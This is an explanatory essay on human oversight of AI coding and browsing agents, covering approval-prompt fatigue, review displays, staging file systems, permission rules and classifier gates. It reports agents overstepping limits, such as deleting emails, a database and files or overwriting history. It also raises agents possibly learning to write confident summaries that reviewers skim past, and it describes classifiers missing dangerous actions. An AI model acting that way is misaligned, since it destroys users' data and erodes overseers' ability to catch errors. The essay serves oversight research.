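Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can affect even the first approval prompt of the day, so rest does not eliminate it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web. One participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent was not using an aquarium's official website, which defeated the point of the task.

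In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that develops more slowly, which she called the irony of automation. As a system takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, but still has to step in when something unusual happens. For example, a developer who lets an agent make every database change for a year will be out of practice when they have to judge a dangerous one.

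Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The experiments support their claim about attention. Their claim about lost skill is plausible, but it rests on research into other kinds of automation and AI use and on developers' own accounts. None of the three experiments followed people long enough to test it.

### What developers do in practice

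Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, too close to 61% to show a real difference.

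"At least one type" is an easy threshold to meet because the survey asked about seven. For individual types, the share of all respondents who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet and outside services. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, and people may not notice how little they read.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy use may partly explain this gap, because heavy users probably hear about more problems and also answer more prompts. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but that adjustment is unlikely to capture every difference between heavy users and others. The result does not support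 the idea that publicizing accidents will make people read their prompts.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. These developers may simply be more careful in general.

Approval prompts are only part of how developers supervise agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run, and reviewed the result. They also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

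Relying on tests fails when the tests don't cover the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never obtained the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some than on others. An employer who checked only whether they had tested the code would have concluded that they were supervising the agent properly.

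Usage data suggest that people rely less on approval prompts as they gain experience. Blockchain News, citing an Anthropic study, reports that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that they interrupted when something seemed unusual.

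These users may be supervising more intelligently by stepping in where it matters instead of approving each step. But someone who is asked to approve every step has less need to interrupt, because they can stop the agent by refusing. The default settings may also explain part of the rise in automatic approval, according to the text of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) in The Greek Courier. At the time, Claude Code asked about each action by default, and some people may have turned the prompts off once they learned how. Interrupting also requires the user to be watching and to act faster than the agent. Summer Yue was watching and still lost more than 200 emails from her inbox.

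### More time and a better display

More time and a clearer account of what the agent did might help hurried approvers catch more errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The participants judged whether the agent's work was correct, not whether to allow an action.

In the first study, one task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed. The screen showed the full record of the agent's steps, but participants found the record long and repetitive.

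The researchers then tried shorter displays. Participants recognized a wrong answer 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so this is only suggestive evidence that the list works better. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had looked reasonable. A flowchart hides errors such as a misread price, which can occur within a sensible series of steps.

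The last study tested an improved version of the list. Participants found errors faster than with the ordinary display, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271, but their overall accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6, and people who are more confident in a wrong answer are less likely to check it again.

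Hossain and colleagues had better results with their displays, probably because their approvers had the easier task of comparing a request with a limit the user had written down. The people checking the aquarium prices had to find out what was true, and no display could show them a fact the agent had missed.

### The case for keeping people in the loop

In 2025, Mitchell and colleagues argued that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. The argument is strongest for unusual situations. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out in a 2026 paper that agents are so flexible that no one can list every sequence of actions in advance, so testing before release will miss some failures. Checking only the final result is too late if the agent has already deleted something along the way.

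People also know things the agent does not. Baude, for example, knew which syllabus he was using. Even an approver who catches only one error in seven will stop some errors that nothing else would have stopped.

The finding that people are poor approvers does not lead Mitchell and colleagues to give up on them. They blame the design of the products and the job, and propose changes to both:

- Approvers could record their own judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it does not steer them.
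- An agent could finish a logical unit of work and submit it as a single diff, which would replace many small prompts.
- Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, and have them regularly do the work without AI to keep up their skills.
- Employers could plant known errors in the agent's output and check whether reviewers catch them.

Anthropic's experiment used the last of these methods and shows how informative a planted error can be. Planting errors regularly would also make reviewers see bad requests more often, which might keep them more alert. But it is a form of workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges, and an employer could use the results to punish people for being tired. The paper does not test any of its proposals on people who approve agents' actions.

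The paper does answer some objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The paper responds that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorize. Another is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, which the paper says relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. Newer models do overstep less in some tests, as Anthropic's sandbox results show, but still often enough that people need to check them.

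The paper also warns of a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. This is a reasonable worry, but the paper does not show that it has happened.

### The case for fewer prompts

Zhong and colleagues start from the same evidence of fatigue and propose removing most of the prompts. Their file system, YoloFS, holds changes in a staging area, shows the agent which files each command changed, and lets it return to the state before the command. YoloFS still prompts the user about a few sensitive locations, and the user's answer for a location applies no matter which command the agent uses to reach it.

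The strongest argument for this design is that people and agents can decide about most changes after a command has run, when they can see what it did.

To test YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 small projects in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. In one, a program that should only have checked the code for faults also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight.

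In the remaining three, the agent mistook the damage for part of the job. One setup script overwrote the project's settings, and the agent judged the new contents "safe and expected for a dependency installation". The changes stayed in the staging area, where a user could have rejected them, but nobody tested whether users would have. Someone who shared the agent's assumption about what a setup script does might well have accepted them, and the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed silent defects even when they were looking for faults. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, whereas a real build can change thousands of files.

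Zhong and colleagues then gave agents 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file:

| System | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the interruptions in Claude Code without making it less useful. Codex needed equally few because it runs commands in a sandbox and asks only when a command has to run outside it. A program answered every prompt with "allow" and, where possible, "don't ask again", so these figures measure how often people would be interrupted, not how well they would decide.

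Staging might have saved Craig's project. A file system can record where a deleted file really is, so the review could have listed the original files as well as the links in the mirror. (YoloFS itself runs on Linux, and Craig was using Windows.) Staging would not have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent deleted it with a request to another company's server. A file system also can't take back an email or a payment.

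Narrow permissions can cover some of those actions, but someone has to choose the permissions. Yan asked 35 participants to set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. During a scripted day, they then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, while people who had set no rules and were asked about every action approved 40%. Overall, the participants who set rules blocked fewer excessive actions than those who didn't.

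Writing the rules may have made people feel safe, but the experiment cannot show this, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later than the other participants. The 16 "never" rules worked as intended, blocking 31 actions without needing anyone's attention. People seem reluctant to commit to such rules, which is a reason for platforms to build in sensible limits, as Replit did when it denied its agent write access to live data.

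A classifier can also approve or block actions in place of a person. Anthropic's blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases of overeager behavior. Anthropic found that in these misses the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, it might treat "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the project's history.

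Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews each action carefully, and it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Few users seem to review ordinary prompts that carefully. For the rest, the classifier is probably an improvement, even allowing for Anthropic's interest in saying so.

### What a review is worth

Whether to ask a person also depends on how much is at stake. A gate pays for itself when:

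probability of an error × probability that the reviewer catches it × loss > cost of the review

Suppose that one action in 10,000 is a harmful error and that a reviewer catches half of these errors. If an error costs $100,000, each review is worth 0.0001 × 0.5 × $100,000, or $5. If it costs $100, each review is worth half a cent. A 30-second review by someone paid $60 an hour costs 50 cents, so it is worth the money only in the first case.

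Reviews also make the agent wait, and reviewers may wrongly refuse good actions. These problems get much worse when requests arrive faster than people can answer them, as they did for Waymo in the power cut.

Under this formula, undo and approval prompts are partly substitutes. If a staging area reduces a $100,000 loss to $100, asking beforehand is no longer worthwhile. Asking remains valuable when the harm can't be undone, as with a leaked password or a deleted volume that had no backup.

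The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer catches half the errors however many prompts there are. The next example compares two ways of using the reviewer when an agent takes 10,000 actions a year, one of which would cause a $100,000 loss. The 5% detection rate is Anthropic's measurement after 50 or more prompts, and the other figures are invented.

| | A prompt for every action | A prompt for the 100 riskiest actions |
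|---|---|---|
| Time for each review | 10 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Yearly cost of reviewing | $1,667 | $100 |
| Chance that the harmful action gets a prompt | 100% | 80% |
| Chance that the reviewer then catches it | 5% | 50% |
| Expected loss avoided | $5,000 | $40,000 |

Asking about every action guarantees that a person will be shown the harmful one, but that person will probably have stopped reading the requests. In this example, asking about only 100 actions avoids eight times as much loss and costs much less. It avoids more loss as long as the selection includes the harmful action more than one time in ten. The hardest actions to select are those like Craig's cleanup script, which looked routine and might have been left out.

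The formula can also account for Bainbridge's irony. Suppose a better model makes half as many errors, and the reviewer, who now sees fewer of them, catches only a quarter instead of half. For a $100,000 loss, the value of each review falls from $5 to $1.25. The user is still safer, because the expected loss that gets past the reviewer falls from $5 to $3.75 per action. But that improvement comes entirely from the better model, since the reviewer now catches a smaller share of the errors.
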